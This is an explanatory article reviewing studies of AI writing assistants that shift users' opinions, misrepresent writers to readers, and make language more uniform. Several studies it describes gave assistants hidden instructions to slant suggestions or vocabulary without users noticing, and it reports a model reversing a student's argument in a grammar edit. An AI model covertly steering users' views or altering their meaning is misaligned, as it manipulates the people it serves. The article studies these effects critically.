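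Rejecting a suggestion did not always remove its influence. Two participants who disliked the assistant's positive tone argued against it, and so still wrote about the subject it had raised. This could help explain why people who accept no suggestions are affected, although arguing against the assistant would more naturally push someone's opinion away from the assistant's view.

Suppose Helen pauses after writing that her son sleeps badly before exams, and the assistant suggests a sentence about schools neglecting art and music. She agrees, accepts it and adds that her daughter's choir was cancelled last spring. Everything in her comment is true, and the choir is her own example. But if the assistant had waited another ten seconds, she might have asked whether exam results would be used to rank teachers, a worry she had as a teacher.

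### How closely writers followed the suggested topics

Bhat and colleagues also used the logs to test whether writers took up the subjects that the assistant raised. They used a language model to help sort the suggestions and the participants' writing into 20 topics, such as "Loneliness and isolation", then compared how often each topic appeared in the suggestions and in the posts. They also repeated the comparison without any text that participants had accepted from the assistant.

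| | Whole post | Participants' own words only |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in how often topics appeared that suggestions could account for | 85% | 51% |
| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each extra percentage point of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion, compared with none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

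For example, 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions were about addiction and distraction. The topic took up 14.5% of the posts written with that assistant, and participants wrote about half of that text themselves.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose one in five people would mention addiction without seeing a suggestion about it, which gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of about 1, so roughly half of those who saw a suggestion would mention addiction. If we count only the words they wrote themselves, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.41, so about 29% would mention it.

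Part of this pattern may run in the opposite direction, because the assistant continued whatever a participant had already written. Someone who began with addiction would probably receive more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is "not strictly causal". Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant wrote more about staying connected, and those with the critical one wrote more about bullying and loneliness. People who wrote alone also covered a wider range of subjects.

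Bhat and colleagues compare the influence of a writing assistant's suggestions to that of news coverage, which can affect what issues people consider important without telling them what to conclude. Writers could not choose which suggestions they saw, though they could refuse any of them.

### Why would beliefs follow?

None of this proves that writing about a topic changes what a person thinks of it. The survey results have several possible explanations, and more than one could be right.

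People may have changed their minds because the assistant told them something they did not know, which would be reasonable. This probably explains some of the shift, but the list of arguments in the first 2026 experiment had a weaker effect than the assistant. In the 2023 study, participants' writing also leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas Jakesch and colleagues would have expected a gradual change if arguments were slowly convincing people.

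The list is an imperfect comparison because people saw it before they started, and some may have skimmed it, while the suggestions kept appearing where they were looking. The experiment therefore shows that how people received the arguments made a difference, but it cannot separate the effect of writing from the effect of paying more attention.

Participants sometimes give the answers they think researchers want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most thought it was about attitudes to social media or how people use writing tools. In the 2026 experiments, unrelated survey questions also helped hide the purpose. A few people may still have adjusted their answers, but only if they noticed the assistant's slant, and most participants did not.

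People can also talk themselves into a view by arguing for it, which is called **self-persuasion**. Williams-Ceci described three versions of this idea to Dolan. In cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe and change their view to remove the conflict. In self-perception, people who are unsure what they think infer their opinion from what they have written. In biased scanning, writing for one side makes its arguments come to mind more easily when people reach the survey question.

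These ideas are much older than AI, and a large study recently tested one of them. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most laboratories asked students to spend up to five minutes writing arguments for higher tuition fees, which students generally oppose. The experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse, and simply told others to begin. A third group wrote about a neutral subject.

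With no AI involved, students who argued for the unpopular policy became more favourable to it than students who wrote the neutral essay. Students who were free to refuse felt freer, but their views did not change significantly more than those of students who had no choice. Dissonance theory predicts a larger change in people who chose to write, since they cannot tell themselves that someone made them do it. Willem Sleegers, one of the lead researchers, still thinks that the change after writing "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory, as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

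The replication makes it more plausible that the act of writing itself changed people's views in the AI experiments. It also casts some doubt on one part of Bhat and colleagues' account, that self-persuasion is strongest when people feel in control. Writers with an assistant may feel in control and may be influenced, without the feeling of control causing the influence.

Of the three explanations, biased scanning best fits the people who accepted no suggestions. They had not copied any of the assistant's words, so they had less of a conflict to resolve and less to infer an opinion from. But they had spent several minutes reading arguments for one side. Williams-Ceci acknowledges that the 2026 experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

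The assistants probably changed more than people's wording. Accepting suggested words to save effort could explain the change in their posts, but not in their survey answers. People also accept AI text for reasons other than convenience. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, most writers preferred an AI-written paragraph to one they had already finished themselves, although the AI version can give readers a different impression of the writer.

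### How far the results apply to ordinary assistants

The researchers gave all these assistants a strong slant to find out what was possible, so the results are most relevant to a company, government or campaign that wants to influence people through a writing tool. Jakesch and colleagues created the slant with only a few lines of hidden instructions and no retraining.

An ordinary assistant could behave differently. The first version of the 2023 assistant went along with participants who argued firmly, despite its instructions to support the opposite view. Without such instructions, an assistant might often strengthen the view a person already has. It could also make people sound less committed, since heavy use was associated with more neutral essays in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues. Both effects could influence what individuals think without shifting a survey average towards one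 side.

An assistant can also be slanted unintentionally. It has to suggest some arguments before others, and Bhat and colleagues note that even apparently neutral models have political and moral biases. They expect writers to read and judge these models' suggestions in much the same way, but limit their strongest conclusions to assistants with an obvious slant.

The assistants also ran on older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). A newer model could offer better arguments in a style closer to the writer's own, which might make its suggestions easier to accept. It could also give a fairer account of both sides. All three studies used suggestions that appear at the cursor, whereas many people now ask a chatbot for a complete draft. Someone who pastes in a finished draft might think about it less than the participants did, and so persuade themselves less, or might have no competing ideas of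 their own.

The evidence comes largely from one group of researchers. Four people worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments, and three of them also wrote the reactive writing study. The 2026 experiments test the original finding on new participants, topics and models. The reactive writing study took its 1,291 sessions from the 2023 data, so it helps explain the original finding but doesn't separately confirm it.

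Participants used the assistant once, on a subject the researchers had chosen, for an audience that did not exist. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media partly because few people have entrenched opinions about it, but the shifts on the death penalty and fracking suggest that the effect is not limited to such subjects. Still, Helen's comment could affect her own children, so she might examine a suggestion more carefully than someone writing for a few dollars.

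Small shifts could still matter if many people use the same assistant. Naaman told Science News that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to reverse an election. But the experiments measured survey answers, and a shift of half a point on a five-point scale will often leave a vote unchanged.

Naaman now writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This follows the order in Flower and Hayes' account. Bhat and colleagues suggest building something similar into the tools. An assistant could finish sentences only when the writer's direction is clear, and put ideas that might change the argument in a sidebar, with several alternatives. Neither study tested whether these measures would prevent an attitude shift.

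### Does the change last?

The 2023 and 2026 experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, with no follow-up weeks later. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. They also sent participants an explanation of the experiment and a link to arguments on both sides, which most of them read.

The closest evidence on persistence comes from writing without AI. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, asked students to argue for or against policies on subjects such as abortion. They randomly assigned each student to defend their own side or the opposite one. Some debated another student by text chat, while others only wrote. Other participants then judged how good the arguments were and whether the writer believed them, and students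 earned more money or course credit for being convincing.

Students who argued for the opposite side moved towards it. When the researchers asked again, typically one to four weeks later, the shift was smaller but still statistically significant, both for debaters and for those who had only written. Writing also made students feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them, but this effect had faded by the follow-up. Only 50 students were in the writing groups, and their sessions were shortly after the 2024 US presidential election, so the size of the lasting change is uncertain.

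Those students had to find the arguments themselves and make them convincing. Gamba and colleagues cite a theory that attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about the reasons for them. Accepting a suggestion takes less thought, so a shift caused by an assistant might fade sooner. But the students did the exercise once, and someone who writes with an assistant every day could meet the same slant hundreds of times a year. Repetition might renew a shift before it fades, or people might learn to recognise the slant and ignore it. Researchers would have to follow regular users for months to find out which.

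## Does AI-assisted writing still convey what the writer meant?

An assistant can misrepresent a writer without changing the writer's mind. The official who reads Helen's comment will judge from the text alone how strongly she opposes the tests, how much she knows and perhaps what sort of person she is. The official might have judged her differently if she had written the comment without help.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues measured this effect in five preregistered studies with 2,939 writers, reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. They call it distortion, meaning a systematic difference between how readers perceive a writer's own text and how they perceive the AI-assisted text that the writer approved. Distortion includes improvements, so it would count if AI made Helen's comment clearer.

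### How AI changed readers' impressions

In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. The writers edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

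Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of the 4,503 cases and preferred their own in 16%.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. About ten people read each paragraph. The main analysis left out cases where the writer preferred their own version, since those writers would probably not have sent the AI text.

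AI assistance changed the average rating on every attribute. These are some of the changes on 100-point scales:

| What readers judged | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +23.4 |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 |
| How clear the text was | +9.5 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How friendly the writer seemed | +4.5 |
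| How open the writer seemed to changing their view | −0.8 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated and richer, and the odds that they thought a writer was a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. If readers thought 80% of writers were native speakers based on paragraphs written without AI, for example, that would rise to about 94% with AI. AI rewriting can also hide other personal information, including clues to personality and mental health, according to Nature Asia.

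The three models distorted impressions in the same directions and by almost the same amount. The writer's input made more difference than the choice of model. Across the 20 attributes measured on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating and 10.2 when it received bullet points. The change fell to 6.0 when the model was asked to "improve" a full paragraph and to 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one. Helen could therefore avoid perhaps half of the distortion by writing a complete draft first.

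A 4.5-point change in apparent extremity would hardly matter in a single comment. But if thousands of parents used an assistant, the education authority could conclude that parents' opinions were firmer and more divided than their own words would have suggested.

### What writers wanted and what they accepted

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to rate how acceptable they would find each kind of change, from 0 to 100. They rated seeming clearer at 80.8 and seeming more informative at 72.5, but seeming more politically extreme at 35.0. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent opinions, emotions or social background, but most approved text that did so.

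Perhaps the writers had not realised AI could have these effects. To test this, the researchers repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning twice, before they edited the AI paragraph and before they chose a version. The warning covered changes that people tend to dislike, changes they tend to welcome, or both, depending on the group. None of the warnings reliably affected how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

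The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, and that writers may be accepting some unwelcome changes in return for better prose. That is plausible, but the warnings described only general tendencies. Helen knows what she means, so she will probably find her meaning in any paragraph that comes close to it. She could believe a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and still think her own paragraph was fine, because the warning doesn't show her how a stranger would read it.

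### Reducing the distortion

A third study, with 769 new writers, tried to stop the AI from making opinions seem more extreme. The AI wrote all its paragraphs from bullet points, the method that had made opinions seem more extreme by the largest amount.

The researchers first added a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position. Apparent extremity still rose by 6.2 points, compared with 7.4 without the instruction, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An instruction may not be enough because the model has only a few bullet points, which don't show how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed to readers.

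The second method, reranking, supplied an estimate of this:

1. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models, which are models that score text. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (against the proposal) to 100 (in favour). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph.
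2. The AI produced several versions of the paragraph.
3. The software chose the version whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph.

Extremity here means distance from the midpoint of 50, so the software compared the two texts like this:

difference = |predicted position of AI text − 50| − |predicted position of writer's own text − 50|

Suppose Helen's bullet points suggest that readers would place her at 30 on a scale where 50 is the middle. One AI version has a predicted position of 15, which is 15 points further from the middle. Another has a predicted position of 33, which is 3 points closer to the middle. The software would choose the second version because it shifts her position less. It also penalised a move towards an extreme about one and a half times as heavily as an equal move towards the middle, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme.

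Reranking reduced the polarising effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. However, writers preferred the AI paragraph in 48.8% of cases with reranking, compared with 58.9% without it.

The likely reason is that writers who seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident and clearer, so choosing a less extreme paragraph often meant choosing a less confident and less clear one. The gains in apparent confidence and clarity, which writers had wanted, both shrank by about 27%.

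Röttger and colleagues think the distortion probably begins in training on human ratings, because raters may favour answers that seem confident, well informed and upbeat. If so, a company that reduced the distortion would risk making its product less popular. But this trade-off may be avoidable, because a moderate view can be stated confidently. Helen, for example, could write that she is certain one test a year is acceptable as long as the results stay private. A model trained to write such sentences might do better than reranking, which could only choose among the versions the AI had produced.

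### Trust and persuasion

Two further studies tested whether the changed impressions affected what readers did and thought. In the first, 802 people played a trust game. For each paragraph they read, they received 20p and decided how much to give its author. They understood that the gift would be tripled and that the author could return some of it. On average, they gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

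In the second, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human paragraphs did.

Both advantages were larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions more in the main study. Readers gave 2.49p more and moved 2.87 points further when the change was large. When it was small, they gave only 0.58p more, and the AI text was no more persuasive than the writer's own.

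Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects come from distortion rather than AI assistance itself. But they could not assign the amount of distortion at random, and AI changed weak writing most. Writers at the 10th percentile for how confident they seemed in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 points for those at the 90th percentile.

If every AI paragraph scored 70 out of 100 for persuasiveness, it would have a 2-point advantage over a strong original that scored 68 and a 25-point advantage over a weak one that scored 45. It would also change readers' impressions far more in the second case. The AI text would be equally persuasive in both cases, so the larger advantage would come from the weaker original.

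The measure of distortion also averaged all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness. Readers may have trusted some writers more only because the AI had explained their views better. Researchers could separate this effect from misrepresentation by having an AI write several versions of the same person's views, equally clear but more or less extreme, and randomly assigning readers to them.

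The advantage could shrink or reverse if people know that AI was involved. Raj, Berg and Seamans found in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that people persistently devalue creative writing when they are told that AI generated it. They may judge political arguments by different standards.

### When an edit changes the argument

The studies described so far measured readers' impressions. Abdulhai and colleagues examined the texts, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) to compare the AI revisions with the students' own.

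The researchers measured meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The students' revisions shifted these numbers slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted them much further and mostly in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut the share of pronouns by 40% to 60%, so impersonal argument often replaced a student's own experience.

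One essay shows what this can do to a conclusion. The student had argued that the country might not be ready for self-driving cars, and Claude Haiku revised the passage for grammar:

| Student's draft | After the grammar edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | The disadvantages no longer win the comparison |
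| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | The hedge has gone |
| No condition | "until we can implement them efficiently" | A doubt has become a delay |
| "lingering tension" | Tension that will last until production costs fall | The text makes a new claim about costs |

The first change matters most because it reverses the student's view that the advantages were no greater than the disadvantages. The edited sentence still concludes that the country is not ready, but the reason it gives no longer supports that conclusion. Correcting the grammar did not require this change. A student checking for spelling mistakes could easily miss it, because the new sentence is fluent and uses nearly the same words.

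The claim that even light edits change meaning needs some qualification. The instruction for what the paper calls minimal edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which does not ask for a light edit. The grammar instruction was narrower, but it came with the expert's comments, many of which were about content. Without those comments, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini shifted the meaning only about a third as much. Someone who asks only for a grammar check would probably see fewer changes than the main results suggest.

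Newer models have a similar effect on style, as van Nuenen found in *Voice Under Revision* (2026). He asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to revise 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of oral histories. All three models used fewer first-person pronouns, fewer words such as "because", longer words and more abstract language. When asked to preserve the author's voice, they changed the style 32% less, but still in the same direction.

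The overall meaning seems to have survived better. Van Nuenen compared the embeddings of each story before and after revision and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Unrelated stories scored 0.22. This is consistent with the finding about the essays, because a revision can be far closer to its original than to an unrelated text and still change it more than the author would have. A high average can also hide serious errors, such as a model swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in one sentence of an essay, because most of the text stays the same.

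### What the 70% figure means

The best-known number from Abdulhai and colleagues comes from their essay trial on whether money leads to happiness, and the paper describes it in two ways. The abstract reports a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral, while the introduction describes a 70% change in essays' stance, from for or against to neutral. A reader could take the second version to mean that 70% of the essays switched to neutral.

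The detailed results support the first version. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. For example, if 18 of the 45 essays written without AI were neutral (40%), about 18 out of 27 essays by heavy users would be neutral (68%).

A proportion cannot exceed 100%, so if the heavy users' proportion was 1.689 times the control group's, the control group's was at most 59%. The two groups therefore differed by at most 41 percentage points, or about 11 of the 27 heavy users' essays.

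The heavy users had also chosen to rely on the model, whereas 12 of the 55 people with access refused to let it generate any of their essay. One heavy user asked for ideas and then told the model to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring true happiness. The essay was balanced because the user had asked for a balanced thesis, although the model's list of ideas may have suggested that thesis.

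Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the neutral essays as a failure to convey people's actual opinions, but some participants may have had mixed opinions about money, and the researchers did not ask for their views before they wrote. However, heavy users described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, though they were about as satisfied with the result.

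These essays became more neutral, while AI made the UK writers seem more extreme. This may be because the UK writers had already stated a position, which the AI turned into a firm, polished argument. A chatbot given only an open question will often present both sides. If Helen asks for a comment about school testing without saying what she thinks, she may get a survey of the debate. If she lists her objections first, the comment may make her sound angrier about the tests than she is, or at least more certain.

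### AI-written peer reviews

Because professionals might take more care than paid volunteers, Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The conference prohibits reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but detection software classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated.

The researchers compared scores for about 9,000 papers that each had at least one AI review and one human review. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews averaged 4.43 and the human reviews averaged 4.13. The abstract describes the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3.

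Human and AI reviews differed more in their reasons than in their scores. Poor clarity was among the main weaknesses in about 14% of human reviews and 6% of AI reviews. AI reviews were more than twice as likely to praise a paper for having reproducible results (roughly 4% of AI reviews and 2% of human reviews).

Comparing reviews of the same papers rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but different people wrote the reviews. Those who broke the rules may have been busier or less interested, and nobody knows what they would have written themselves. The results show that AI reviews give editors a different picture of a paper, but they cannot show how much any reviewer's own judgement changed.

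### When the writer's own text falls short

People do not always manage to say what they mean on their own, though most of this research treats their unassisted text as the standard. Of the UK writers who preferred the AI paragraph, 52% (about a third of all cases) said it reflected their opinion better than their own. In a pilot study for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), 20 experts rated AI-improved scientific passages as easier to understand and more exciting overall.

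Writers can also misjudge whether AI-assisted text sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own writing. The participants spent at least two minutes on each draft, and their edits moved it towards their usual style. By a computer measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the participants wrote alone, yet participants felt that the edited texts represented them equally well.

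The case for assistance is stronger when someone writes in a second language. Suppose Rosa, another parent at the school, learned English as an adult. She has a precise objection to the tests, but her draft is short and full of mistakes, and an official might underestimate her knowledge and the strength of her view. An assistant could correct that impression. The study of UK writers compared the AI text with the writer's own text, not with what the writer believed, so this correction would count as distortion.

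Researchers could test accuracy more directly by asking readers to guess the writer's rating on the 0 to 100 scale, first from the writer's paragraph and then from the AI version. If the guesses from the AI version were closer to the writer's actual rating, the assistant would have helped the writer communicate, even if it had made the opinion seem more extreme.

Rosa also faces a risk that Helen does not. The edit that reversed the student's comparison depended on the order of two nouns, and someone less fluent in English might find such a change harder to notice. The trial by Abdulhai and colleagues included only native speakers, so it offers no evidence on how often this happens to other writers. Rosa could ask the assistant to translate its version back into her first language and check the argument there, though the translation might introduce new mistakes.

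## Are people writing and speaking more alike because of AI?

If two people run their comments through a chatbot, the comments may come out more alike. Homogenisation is a loss of variety in wording, ideas or choices across a group. Texts written with AI are more alike in several respects than texts people write alone, but there is much less evidence that people's own habits have become more similar.

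Individual writers can easily miss it when AI makes their ideas more like other people's. Kreminski (2024) compared people who used ChatGPT to come up with ideas with people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards that prompts creative thinking. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but ideas from different people were more alike when they used ChatGPT.

### Why models favour common wording

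Suppose the parents who oppose the tests have three ways of making the same complaint. If the education authority picks two of these parents at random, the chance that they use the same phrase is the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, that is:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

Now suppose an assistant suggests the most common phrase to every parent. Half accept it, regardless of what they would have written themselves, and the other half keep their own wording.

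| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| "Too much pressure" | 60% | 80% |
| "Too stressful" | 30% | 15% |
| "Frightening for some children" | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that two parents use the same phrase | 46% | 66.5% |

Every parent may be happy with the result, but the authority now hears less about frightened children.

An assistant would not have this effect if it suggested each phrase as often as parents use it. But developers can adjust a setting called temperature, which controls how random the output is. A low temperature makes the most likely words even more likely.

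Training on human ratings can narrow the range further. For example, if raters only slightly prefer "too much pressure" but training triples its weight relative to the other two phrases, the weights go from 60, 30 and 10 to 180, 30 and 10. The model would then use that phrase 82% of the time, and two of its answers would match 69% of the time.

In their review *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) report that reinforcement learning, including training on human ratings, has improved models' reasoning but reduced the variety of their style. Methods that push a model towards novelty often make its text less coherent, so developers may have to give up some quality to get more variety.

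Switching to another company's chatbot may not make people's writing much more varied. A team led by Liwei Jiang found that models from different companies gave similar answers to open-ended tasks, sometimes in identical words, according to The Decoder. In a separate study described by Neuroscience News, researchers gave people and models standard creativity tasks. Answers from different models were far more alike than answers from different people.

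### How AI could make language more uniform

People can publish text that a model wrote. They can also pick up words from AI text and use them later without AI help, or simplify their own language so that a machine can process it.

People can publish AI text without changing their own habits, and the effect on published language would end if they stopped using the tools. But when people borrow words from AI or simplify their language, their own habits change, and this could continue after they stop using the tools. A study that counts words in published text usually mixes these effects together.

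### How much of the web AI has written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. The researchers used software to look for AI text in almost half a million English-language webpages from 2021 to 2026. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them.

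Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, the figure was over a third. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center acknowledges in its methodology that these are not a random subset of the web.

The software flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of these were probably false alarms. By early 2026 it was flagging 9.4%, an increase far too large for that error rate to explain. On .edu and .gov pages, the figure was still about 1%.

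Bestvater and colleagues also counted features typical of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. The frequency of a set of words that models use unusually often, including "crucial" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0 per 10,000.

These counts include the AI-written pages, so they cannot show whether human writers have changed. Removing the flagged pages would not fully solve the problem. The detector looks for patterns in wording, so it might also flag pages by people who have picked up AI's writing habits.

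### Variety in stories, news and research

A rise in certain words does not show whether texts have become more alike overall. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured variety directly in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. Most of these are creative stories from Reddit, local news articles from the website Patch and summaries of computer science papers, all published between 2018 and 2024.

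The researchers scored each text on five features, such as how many of its words appear only once and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They then calculated the variance of the scores for each month. Variance measures how widely the texts spread around their average, so a low figure means that the texts were similarly complex. To see whether ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the trend, they fitted this model to each of the three collections:

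variance = starting level + a × (months since start) + b × (0 before release, 1 after) + c × (months since release)

Here, a is the original trend, b is any sudden jump at the release and c is the change in trend afterwards. In all three collections c was negative, so variety either began to fall or fell faster. Only the local news showed a significant sudden drop. In the research summaries, variety was already falling before ChatGPT, but the decline became more than twice as steep afterwards.

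Sourati and colleagues also used detection software to estimate each month's share of AI-written text, then tested whether this share helped predict later changes in variety. It did for the research summaries and the Reddit stories, but not for the news. The Reddit test looked back over 20 months, and ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months when the data ended, so this result depends on a short record. The monthly variety figures also combine human and AI text, so they could have fallen even if nobody's own writing had changed.

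A controlled test avoids some of these problems. Researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research summaries written before ChatGPT and asked three AI models to rephrase them or correct their grammar. Variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 main comparisons. It rose in one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research summaries. The test shows that AI editing can make a collection of texts more uniform even if the people who wrote them haven't changed.

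The abstract gives reductions in variance of 21% to 50%. These figures make the change sound larger than it is because variance uses squared distances from the average. Measured by standard deviation, the square root of variance, the spread narrowed by about 11% to 29%.

AI editing also made it harder to infer who had written a text. The researchers trained software to guess the political party of members of the US Congress from their speeches. It scored 0.66 on the originals and 0.59 on the AI versions, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score 0.49. The software was also more likely to classify the writers of edited texts as older, male or Democrats, so editing did not make the texts neutral. However, it was trained on unedited speeches, so some of its mistakes may have occurred because AI prose differs from its training data.

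The paper also reports that rewriting erased known links between personality and word choice, but some of these links barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which moved it from just inside to just outside the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Words in unscripted speech

People can paste a chatbot's sentences into their writing but not into a live conversation, so speech is better evidence of changed habits. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) collected English-language podcasts, and the latest version of their study runs to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes with at least two speakers and speech that audio software classified as spontaneous.

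To find the words ChatGPT favoured, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit human texts and compared the vocabulary before and after. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list for the early models. For each favoured word, they then combined other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT into a "synthetic control", which estimates how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had never appeared.

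Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was just over 30% in education and business podcasts, although the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. A general sample showed a weak increase of 9%, and sports podcasts showed a decrease of 7%.

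Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after its release and eight became less common. The rise was clear for 13 words, and the fall was clear for two. The same analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT showed no similar rise.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the other synonym in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

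People therefore probably borrow words from chatbots, at least briefly. The podcast speakers could also have picked up "delve" from articles or colleagues. People copy each other's words about as much as they copy a chatbot's, but a popular chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people, far more than any colleague does.

Borrowing a word does not always reduce variety. If "frightening" rose from 10% to 20% of the parents' complaints and "too much pressure" fell from 60% to 50%, the chance that two parents make the same complaint would drop from 46% to 38%. A rare word reduces variety only once it becomes common enough to replace the alternatives. The podcast study did not test whether "delve" had become that common.

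### Simplifying language for machines

In August and September 2026, several articles asked whether chatbots were making people more robotic. They drew on a paper in the journal *AI & Society* by Inci Toral-Manson and colleagues, who call the process "robotoid humanness". In their account, a person says something, the machine responds and the person adjusts. In an example from IBM's *Are you starting to sound like the chatbots you talk to?* (2026), a person arguing with a customer service bot drops the niceties and the backstory and restates the request in terms the bot can handle.

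The paper behind the University of Birmingham's announcement *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* is theoretical, as Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) points out. It proposes experiments to test whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations with AI. The researchers expect the effect to be strongest with the most humanlike systems. The announcement, however, presents the effect as something the research "has found".

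Some older evidence suggests that people could copy AI's wording less as it becomes more capable. The psycholinguist Holly Branigan and her colleagues found that people were more likely to copy the wording of basic, outdated computers than that of advanced ones, according to The American Scholar's *Tuesdays with Siri*. She suggests that people do this to help a machine they think is bad at language. If so, they would have less reason to simplify their language for a chatbot that understands them well.

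Studies of voice assistants give some support to the idea that using AI can change how people speak. An earlier version of the review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), cites research in which such assistants led people to soften their accents. Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* describes a 2022 study that found children in homes with voice commands became curt with people. These assistants understood much less than current chatbots do.

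### Indian and American writers

Unlike the assistants in the opinion experiments, the one in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) had no hidden instructions to argue for one side. In the study, 60 people in India and 58 in the US wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking a boss for leave. A random group from each country received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

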